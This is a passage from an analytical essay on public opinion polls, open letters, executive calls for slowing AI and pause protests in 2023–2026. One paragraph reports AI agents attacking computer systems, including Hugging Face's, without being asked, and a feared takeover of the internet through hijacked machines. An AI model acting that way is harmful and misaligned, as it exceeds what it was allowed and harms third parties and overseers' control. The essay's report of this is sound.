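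These differences are much larger than a poll's usual margin of error. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50 per cent, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*). With 1,004 people, it is 3.1 percentage points, so about 95 out of 100 such samples would land within 3.1 points of the answer from the whole population. FLI published a wider margin of 4.7 points for its sample of 1,004, probably because it weighted the answers to match the 2024 electorate and account for people's performance on attention checks. Heavy weighting makes a sample less precise, in this case about as precise as a simple random sample of 435.

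FLI's 80 per cent is 21 points higher than the 59 per cent at Rutgers. Even if the Rutgers poll had a margin of error as large as FLI's published 4.7 points, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 6.6 points. Some of the difference may come from the six months between the polls or from FLI's restriction to likely voters, but the main cause is probably the wording of the questions, which margins of error don't cover.

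The choice between "regulate", "pause" and "ban" matters at least as much. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 American adults in May 2024 about several policies for AI systems able to feel or perceive. That is an unusual subject, but using one sample makes the comparison cleaner than one between separate polls. Sixty-six per cent agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately, while 31 per cent agreed with an outright ban. Each person saw a random half of the statements, so roughly 410 people answered each one, but a 35-point gap is too large to be due to chance even with samples that small.

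In the same survey, 41 per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, ten points more than the share who wanted governments to ban them. Some people apparently think developers should hold back but don't want governments to force them to.

Support for stopping superintelligence is also mostly conditional. In FLI's 2025 survey, about two-thirds of respondents said it should not be developed until it is safe or should never be developed, but fewer than a third said never. Campaigners and industry lobbyists can therefore each honestly cite a figure that supports their side. People who accept "not until it is safe" may also disagree widely about what would count as proof and who should judge it.

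General questions about AI can even make the public look favourable to it. Barrab, in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reports a July 2026 HarrisX survey of 2,011 registered voters in which 56 per cent had a favourable view of AI and 36 per cent an unfavourable one. In Pew's survey a month earlier, only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The two results are compatible, because Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose, and many people who find a chatbot useful at work may still worry about what AI will do to the country.

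### What people in seven countries preferred

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Swedish political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg report a survey that relies less on a single loaded pair of statements. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country.

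Respondents first rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average support was strong in every country, though highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in South Africa and India.

The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in their aim (protecting people from harm or strengthening innovation), who would develop the rules (governments or technology firms) and where the rules would apply (nationally or internationally). After reading about the benefits and risks, each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

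Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals aimed at it 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps for government over industry and for international over national rules. The 12-point figure understates the preference because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs, so people could not choose between aims. If all of the difference came from the other 57 per cent, people choosing directly between the two favoured safety over innovation by about 21 points, or roughly 60 to 40.

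That lead is clear but much smaller than FLI's 80 to 10. The two figures measure different things, and respondents in the experiment could not choose to have no regulation. Even so, when both aims sounded respectable, respondents chose innovation in a large minority of cases.

The study is also useful because most polling on AI restraint comes from the United States. People in Brazil, South Africa and India also preferred safety, though only modestly in India. In China the result pointed the same way but was too weak to rule out chance. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms to rules written by governments, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private alternatives where the state seems less able to govern a complicated technology. They recruited respondents through an online panel matched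 to the population by age, gender and education, which still left out people who are offline, a larger share of the population in India than in Germany.

Public demand for international rules was weakest in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement to a treaty would matter most. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation.

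Left-right ideology made no difference to support for regulation or to the kind of rules people preferred. People's views of how risky and unpredictable AI was did matter, as did how much they expected it to affect them personally. Opinion that depends on perceived risk could change quickly after an accident, or weaken if years passed without one.

### Four worries that call for different laws

People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may be worried about layoffs, children's use of chatbots, electricity bills or a machine that nobody can switch off. A law that addresses one of these concerns may do nothing about the others.

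Job loss is the most widespread worry that pollsters have measured directly. Besides Pew's 71 per cent, nearly 8 in 10 adults in the Gallup and Bentley poll expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and only 6 per cent expected it to add any. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about 7 in 10 expected cuts, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. A legislature could respond with retraining, notice before layoffs, a tax on automation or limits on replacing staff, but most such laws would still allow companies to train ever more capable models.

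Worries about children lead to rules on particular products. In FLI's February poll, 73 per cent agreed that AI should not replace meaningful relationships and that children deserve extra protection, while 15 per cent preferred to allow AI tutors and companions without strict limits. Such rules could require age checks or ban designs that encourage emotional dependence. They would restrict what a chatbot may do with children but need not affect how powerful the underlying model is.

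Electricity prices depend on who pays for the power stations and lines that data centres need. Regulators could make the operators pay, and residents who object only to their bills would then have no reason to oppose data centres. Limiting data centre construction would slow AI more than charging operators would, because developers need the computing capacity.

Only fear of losing control leads directly to restraint on frontier AI, through licences, compulsory safety tests or a moratorium. But the demands that follow from this fear would burden developers to very different degrees. An off switch is hard to argue against, although 14 per cent in the AI Policy Institute's poll did not back one, and a developer might accept the requirement without delaying any models. A moratorium would stop the developer's most valuable work. The 8 in 10 who told AP-NORC that human control was very important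 did not say which measure they had in mind, so a government could claim to have satisfied them with either an off switch or a moratorium.

The same person can also hold several of these worries. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who put the loss of jobs first, including his own, and then brought up the film *The Terminator*. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". People who feel that way may express concern in a poll but never join a campaign.

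### How much AI matters to voters

Pollsters measure salience, the weight of an issue compared with others, in two main ways. The first is to let people answer in their own words, as Gallup does when it asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). This shows what is already on people's minds. Economic problems usually make up a large share of the answers, and in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series they accounted for 38 per cent in August 2026 and 31 per cent in September.

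The second way is to offer a list, which helps less familiar issues because people see them named. Even so, few voters chose AI when Echelon Insights (2026) asked them in June 2026 to pick the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from 16 options. One per cent put AI first and 3 per cent put it second. Across the two choices, the cost of living got 46 per cent and political corruption 29 per cent. AI's total of 4 per cent compares with the 64 per cent of adults in AP-NORC's poll who think AI is moving too fast.

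In July 2026, ahead of November's congressional elections, Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates talk about. Economic issues led the answers (*Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*, 2026). In the same survey, 42 per cent thought of their vote as a vote against Trump and 22 per cent as a vote for him. The survey took place months before election day, so it cannot establish what finally decided people's votes.

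Voters also had little reason to favour one party over the other on AI. When Pew Research Center asked which party people agreed with on AI policy, 51 per cent of adults said neither. A voter who cared a lot about AI would have had to study individual candidates, which takes more effort than voting by party.

AI also ranks low outside the United States. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), a study of 107 countries and areas, found that people's top concerns were the economy, work, governance and safety.

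These rankings probably understate how much AI-related worries matter. A programmer who fears losing her job to AI may choose "jobs and the economy", which got 23 per cent in the Echelon poll, and a pensioner who blames AI for his electricity bill may choose the cost of living. Both could vote because of AI without being counted among the people who chose it. But a candidate could win them over by promising more jobs or cheaper power, without promising to restrain AI.

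An issue that ranks low can still influence politicians. Abortion got 2 per cent across the two choices in the Echelon poll, yet few American politicians would think it safe to ignore voters who care about it. The question measures how many people put an issue near the top, but not how firmly a small group will vote on it or how well that group is organised. The environment and climate change, Suleyman's favoured precedent, together got 6 per cent, barely more than AI, after decades of campaigning.

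Politicians' beliefs about public opinion may matter as much as public opinion itself. In spring 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to name the three issues that would matter most to Americans in the midterm elections. Ninety-three per cent named inflation and the cost of living, 14 per cent named energy, and 6 per cent named AI or data centres.

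## Open letters and public appeals

People worried about AI can go slightly further than answering a poll by signing an open letter. A signature counts most when the signatory knows the subject, because the letter then shows expert concern to people who cannot judge the technical arguments themselves. A minister who proposes an unfamiliar restriction can also point to a list of Nobel laureates who signed a letter, rather than defend a personal fear. If the letter makes a specific demand, people can check later whether it was met. Organisers seldom achieve all of this at once, because each added detail gives some potential signatories a reason to refuse.

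### The two letters of 2023

FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 1,000 people had signed by the time newspapers reported the letter a week later, and more than 30,000 had signed by September.

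No leading laboratory paused, and within a year Google had released Gemini, Anthropic had released Claude 3, and Musk had launched his own AI company. The letter had more effect on legislators. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act distanced themselves from its more alarming passages but agreed with its core message and asked for a summit of world leaders.

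In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not deceive people or act on their own to any great extent, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. This argument is fair for laboratory research but weaker for government, because treaties, inspectors and verification methods take years to build, and in 2026 the industry's own staff were complaining that none of these existed.

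On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it at its release, including Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Suleyman also signed. The center later explained that the statement was meant to establish a consensus about the risks, whereas FLI's letter had called for a specific policy on a clear timetable.

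Politicians took up the sentence quickly. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September, and in November 28 countries and the EU signed a non-binding declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit that acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm. The process had already begun when the sentence appeared, since the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of the same three companies six days earlier. The sentence probably made it easier for some officials to state publicly a position they already held.

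The sharpest early criticism of such letters came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models. Within days of the pause letter, they argued that talk of imaginary powerful minds drew attention away from the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data on a huge scale and concentrating power in a few hands.

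Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe grew more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and the immediate harms remained their greater concern. The experiments measured the concern of ordinary readers, not how legislators divide their time. Committee days are limited, and a hearing on extinction may still take the place of one on workplace surveillance.

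### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, is almost as short as the extinction sentence but contains a demand (full text in Hardin). The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and it also has "strong public buy-in". Unlike the six-month pause, the prohibition has no end date. It also doesn't apply to existing products, which made it easier for people who like using chatbots to sign.

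The proposal goes further than an ordinary safety rule, because a developer that passed every safety test would still have to wait for public support. Russell, who signed, understated this when he said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

It is also unclear which systems the prohibition would cover. FLI's announcement defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The more usual definition is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all such tasks. A system could meet the first definition long before the second, so lawmakers would have to choose between them.

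FLI did not name anyone to decide when either condition is met, and the choice would matter a great deal. The scientific condition would reverse the present burden of proof, since companies can now build a system while experts argue about it, and under the prohibition they could not. Drug regulation works in a similar way, but regulators can rely on trials with a few thousand volunteers. No comparably small trial exists for a machine whose main danger is that people may be unable to contain it, so scientists would have to extrapolate from weaker systems.

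The verb in that condition also makes it harder to meet. To agree that development "will be" safe, scientists must predict how companies will behave, as well as establish what engineers know how to do. A sound method would not be enough if a hurried company might skip it. FLI's February 2026 poll asked voters about an easier condition, a consensus that superintelligence "can be" developed safely (Future of Life Institute, *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI*, 2026).

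It is also unclear whose agreement would count. Many of the best-informed researchers work for companies that would profit from superintelligence, and whoever picked a committee's members could largely determine whether it reached a consensus. The closest thing to a suitable body may be the international group of experts that writes the International AI Safety Report for governments, but it summarises evidence and records disagreements, and has no power to issue permits. Its chairman, Bengio, also signed the statement, which would do little to reassure the companies.

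Public buy-in raises a different problem, because superintelligence built in one country would affect people in every country. The statement provides no rule for what happens if Americans consent and Indians do not. Polls would be a poor measure because a change of wording can greatly alter the result. A referendum or a vote in a legislature would be harder to manipulate, although legislatures sometimes approve things that most voters dislike. The statement also sets no threshold for public support. In FLI's own 2025 survey, 30 per cent of Americans said that superhuman AI should never be developed, so even if everyone else came to support it, support would reach only 70 per cent.

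A vague condition can still bind if a government adopts it. In 1976 the Danish prime minister made nuclear power conditional on broad public support, and the country stayed without reactors. The superintelligence statement's condition of "strong public buy-in" was no vaguer, but in October 2025 no government was willing to adopt it.

The list of signatories was unusually broad. It included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, but also Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed, as did Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Meghan, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and an adviser to the Pope on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, seven former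 members of Congress from both parties also signed, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the extinction sentence, did not sign.

This breadth gives Republicans and Democrats different names to cite, but it is less useful than it looks because the politicians whom FLI publicised had left office and would never have to vote on the demand. The signatories also want different things. Bengio described what must happen in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while Moore called building it immoral and "completely unnecessary". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about machines that groom children and sell advertising. They can campaign together as long as the aim is to stop something, but they would probably split if a panel of scientists announced that superintelligence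 was safe.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of the launch and almost 65,000 in its October newsletter. By mid-June 2026 it listed 134,015. Nearly half of these date from the first days, and the rest arrived at an average of roughly 300 a day. FLI checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the names. These checks matter because pranksters had added false signatures to the 2023 letter, including Xi Jinping's.

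Critics of the statement, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, mainly objected that it was vague, since it did not explain how to carry out a moratorium or how hard that would be. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the exchange, the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus motivates people to work out the details. There is some evidence for Alexander's view, since the 2023 letter specified a length of time and a technical threshold, and no company complied with it. Lawmakers did propose details in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). But the bill's ban would be permanent, which drops both conditions the coalition had agreed on, and the bill may have been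 prompted more by that month's alarms than by the statement, which was eleven months old.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI's next appeal, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, was wider still. Hardin (2026) announced it on 4 March 2026, in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, as the principles of an "emerging pro-human movement". Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) lists the declaration's five headings for potential signatories: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, preserving human agency and liberty, and making AI companies responsible and accountable.

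The poll that FLI released with the Declaration tested the principles in more detail. They include the prohibition on superintelligence, off switches, safety tests for chatbots before release, legal liability for defects, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. The principles respond to the charge of distraction by covering existing harms as well as superintelligence. One endorser, Megan Garcia, sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. However, a legislature could satisfy several of the principles, such as those on labelling or children's chatbots, without slowing frontier AI at all.

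Organisations as well as individuals could endorse this document. Those that did include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main federation of trade unions, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The published list has hundreds of entries, but it repeats some names and includes many very small businesses, so its length is a poor measure of support. The unions matter more because they already have members, staff and money, which individual signatures don't provide.

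In its first nine months, the Declaration led mainly to more campaigning. FLI held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026. Ekō, an online campaign group, set a target of one million signatures and told supporters that the people behind the Declaration would then deliver it to policymakers and company executives. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says that better AI will "only happen if people everywhere demand it", the strong form of Suleyman's claim. FLI's open letters page gives a signature count for the superintelligence statement but not for the Declaration.

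All these appeals face the objection that filling in a web form takes less effort than marching, and that 134,015 names from around the world look few beside the 18 million Americans who voted on the nuclear freeze. This objection is strongest against the totals, because some individual signatories put more at stake. A senior researcher who publicly opposes an employer's main project is taking a risk, and a retired admiral is putting a reputation built over decades behind the appeal.

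Signing an appeal takes little effort, but it can also help put pressure on legislators. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, an appeal by popular online video makers for a global slowdown through international agreements, asks Americans for a postal code so that the organisers can send each signature to the right member of Congress. A representative has more reason to notice 500 constituents than 100,000 people who live elsewhere. But those constituents have influence only if they might vote differently, and a signed form can't show whether they would.

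### Executives ask for a slowdown

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published their own appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. More than 1,200 people had signed by 29 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, were among the signatories. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down but did not yet ask anyone to use it. They explained that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

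Amodei went further on 12 September, when he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that recursive self-improvement had begun to speed up progress across the industry. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

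Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek a global arrangement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei called for a slowdown but ruled out a pause in model training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

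Neither of his reasons concerned petitions or polls. If they were his real reasons, one of the most prominent calls for restraint by an executive was prompted more by events inside the laboratories than by the public, which counts against the claim that citizens must force containment. However, he only called for restraint, and the one commitment that came with the call was voluntary.

Eleven days later Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said. Both asked governments to set safeguards, and Amodei proposed common testing standards and an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports the responses. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives could not be ignored "because they are right", and promised to put control of AI at the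 centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said such worries did not justify pausing development or creating new global governance. China's ambassador warned against technological cliques and recommended open-source models.

The appeal therefore helped a government that already wanted to act justify doing so, but had no visible effect on the two governments whose companies lead the field. Trump had announced the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Campaigners wanted more than speeches. When heads of state jointly called for control of frontier models, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded by urging immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

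Some critics regard warnings by executives as advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful, which appeals to investors. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that its name is "existential risk". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues more carefully that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, he should not set the pace, because he runs the company that is winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, and that the bank supervisors he takes as a model are effective only because government penalties back them.

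The simplest reply is that a warning can be true even if it is good for business. Hinton and Bengio do not sell chatbots, and they had been saying much the same for three years. Trump, who called the push for limits a "conspiracy", unintentionally gave another reply when he asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them. Neither reply refutes Karpf's argument, which is about who should have the power to decide and does not depend on whether the danger is real.

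FLI's leaders, who certainly believe in the danger, came to a similar view of Anthropic. In November they joined the psychologist Steven Pinker, the writer Rutger Bregman, a co-founder of Musk's AI company and others in condemning its pursuit of recursive self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling prospective investors that the same work was a competitive advantage. It also cites evidence from METR, an independent evaluator, that AI development at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, and notes that the company had withdrawn a promise to pause unsafe development. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, wanted Anthropic to stop and to push for binding legislation that would make its competitors stop too. That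 same month, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and listed voluntary steps his company had taken.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

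The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. They also cite the July statement by employees as an early sign of coordination. They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to one company slowing down alone, or to several asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

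The plaintiffs would have to prove that an agreement existed, and a court may find only that four executives voiced the same opinion in public. Showing harm could be just as hard, since the companies had had less than a week to make anyone's subscription worse. But if there was an agreement, good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

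Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that the work did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often attacks technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would grant them an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a way to structure safety talks without a waiver.

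The suit shows how little room there is for voluntary restraint. Companies that slow down alone may lose customers to their rivals, and they may be sued if they coordinate a slowdown. A statute binding every company would remove both risks, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for one. Trump had rejected that idea before they sued.

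## Pause campaigns and street protest

Marching for a pause takes more effort than signing a letter, so a crowd is better evidence of commitment than a petition with the same number of names. Measured by the size of its protests, the movement for AI restraint was tiny in 2023. It grew quickly but was still small at the end of 2026. Its biggest surge in recruits followed events inside the AI companies.

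### The groups and their demands

PauseAI is one of the oldest groups that hold regular street protests about AI. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in 2023. It is now a federation of national chapters. PauseAI US shares the name but operates independently.

In a review of its work in early 2026, PauseAI UK described the goal as a global pause agreed between countries, with a new international agency deciding when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system, which would help states that feared missing out on the benefits to bargain for a share. PauseAI UK thinks governments could enforce the agreement because so few companies make advanced chips.

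The other groups disagree with PauseAI about how much to stop, and about how politely to ask.

| Group | Main demand | Usual tactics | Size or resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A global pause under a treaty | Marches, letters, meetings with legislators | British chapter: about £100,000 a year and 100 reliable participants in early 2026 |
| StopAI | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Blockades of company offices, inviting arrest | A small core in the San Francisco area |
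| ControlAI | A prohibition on superintelligence | Briefings for legislators, advertising, polls | Over 100 British parliamentarians backed its campaign by December 2025 |
| Stop the AI Race | Company heads promise to pause if their rivals do | Marches to company offices | A partner in the October 2026 walkout |
| Irreplaceable | A freeze, then federal law | Walkouts | 18 partner organisations for its first walkout |
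| Pull the Plug | Citizens' assemblies whose decisions bind the government | Marches, university campaigns | Members, foundations and individual donors |

A government could satisfy some of these groups and leave others furious. Pull The Plug's *About Us* describes the group as neither against technology nor anti-AI, and asks ministers to carry out whatever juries of ordinary people decide. A jury might vote to let AI development continue, which PauseAI could hardly accept. Stop the AI Race asks companies to promise to pause if everyone else does. This is a much smaller demand at first, because a company can keep developing AI until everyone else agrees.

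### From two people to three hundred

PauseAI held its first protest in Britain outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. "There were just the two of us," the group's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. By that October, organisers were planning a day of protest in San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, a post inviting people to join, promised camaraderie and drinks afterwards.

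Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported in its newsletter that a picket was due on 1 November at Bletchley Park, the site of Britain's AI Safety Summit. It also reported a poll by ControlAI and YouGov in which 60 per cent of Britons supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. That share is equivalent to more than 30 million adults, but by early 2025 PauseAI UK's largest protest had still drawn fewer than 50 people.

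In September 2025 a few campaigners went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of StopAI, fasted outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and asked the company to stop. Michaël Trazzi, a documentary-maker who later started Stop the AI Race, fasted outside Google DeepMind in London until health problems made him give up. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if its rivals did too. Newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic covered the protests, but neither company agreed to the demands during the strikes.

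On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put the crowd at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction had often seen each other as a distraction, but the two groups brought roughly equal numbers. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd "We do not agree on everything" but said they had all concluded that AI should slow down.

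Pull the Plug estimated that crowd at 500, while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". PauseAI UK explained that marchers come and go, and that nobody can see a whole crowd at once when it exceeds a few hundred. Estimates that differ by a factor of two or three are therefore compatible, but a tenfold difference probably means that someone overestimated out of enthusiasm.

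### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts when he resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so many fewer people will have read the posts.

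Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time a senior colleague still at the company publicly agreed. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

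Coxon's warning was also hard to dismiss as marketing. He told Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of recklessness too. He also said in the interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, a detail that campaigners seldom repeat. The most widely viewed warning about AI companies was therefore a prediction about what the pressure to race would do, and it did not expose any particular misconduct.

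Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, though news of AI agents hacking companies had also alarmed people. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who had put her degree on hold to campaign, told Huck in *The people fighting back against an AI future* that she had helped organise an emergency protest. Campaigners then cited Hubinger's figure at the gates of Downing Street, and IBTimes UK used it in the headline of *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026).

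On the day of the Downing Street protest, the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, told a trade union congress that the government had to "heed the warnings" of those "at the forefront" of developing AI, by which she meant insiders rather than the protesters. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's posts with uniting three US senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill.

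PauseAI UK had expected something like this. In its review, the group predicted that progress in AI would be "the primary driver of our growth", and it had decided to leave mass persuasion to others and concentrate on organising people who were already worried. The events of September support that plan but complicate Suleyman's claim that citizens must force the industry to change, because an industry insider alarmed the citizens. The campaign could give frightened people something to join, and without it many might have gone back to worrying alone.

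### The marches of autumn 2026

Irreplaceable, a group founded by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and trade unions, launched in August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI", according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). It called a national walkout for 20 October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* advertised the event with quotations from Coxon, Hubinger and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. It also claimed that Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink" after the New York rally of June 1982. But the two governments never negotiated the freeze that the marchers wanted, and they took five years to sign a different treaty.

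People rallied in about 50 American cities and campuses. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The same turnout at every site would have made a national total of around 1,200. Some sites were surely busier, but even 200 people at each would have made only 10,000. Protesters in San Francisco carried placards against data centres' use of water and unelected technology companies, so a freeze on frontier AI was only part of what brought people out.

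Campaigners for an international treaty held marches on 14 November, and PauseAI UK marched in London a week later. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported hundreds of people. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Jordan Mills, 2026) put the number at around 1,000 and noted that PauseAI called it its largest rally so far. One marcher, a 33-year-old called Chris, admitted that his fears sounded like science fiction but wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems.

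PauseAI UK had estimated, very roughly, that attendance at its protests doubled every seven months. At that rate, turnout would have grown from 300 in February to about 710 by 21 November (300 × 2^(8.7 ÷ 7)). Reports of the November turnout ranged from several hundred to 1,000, so the march was about as big as the trend implied, even though tens of thousands of people had joined the campaign since February. Even if 1,000 people marched, no more than one in twenty of the new recruits can have attended.

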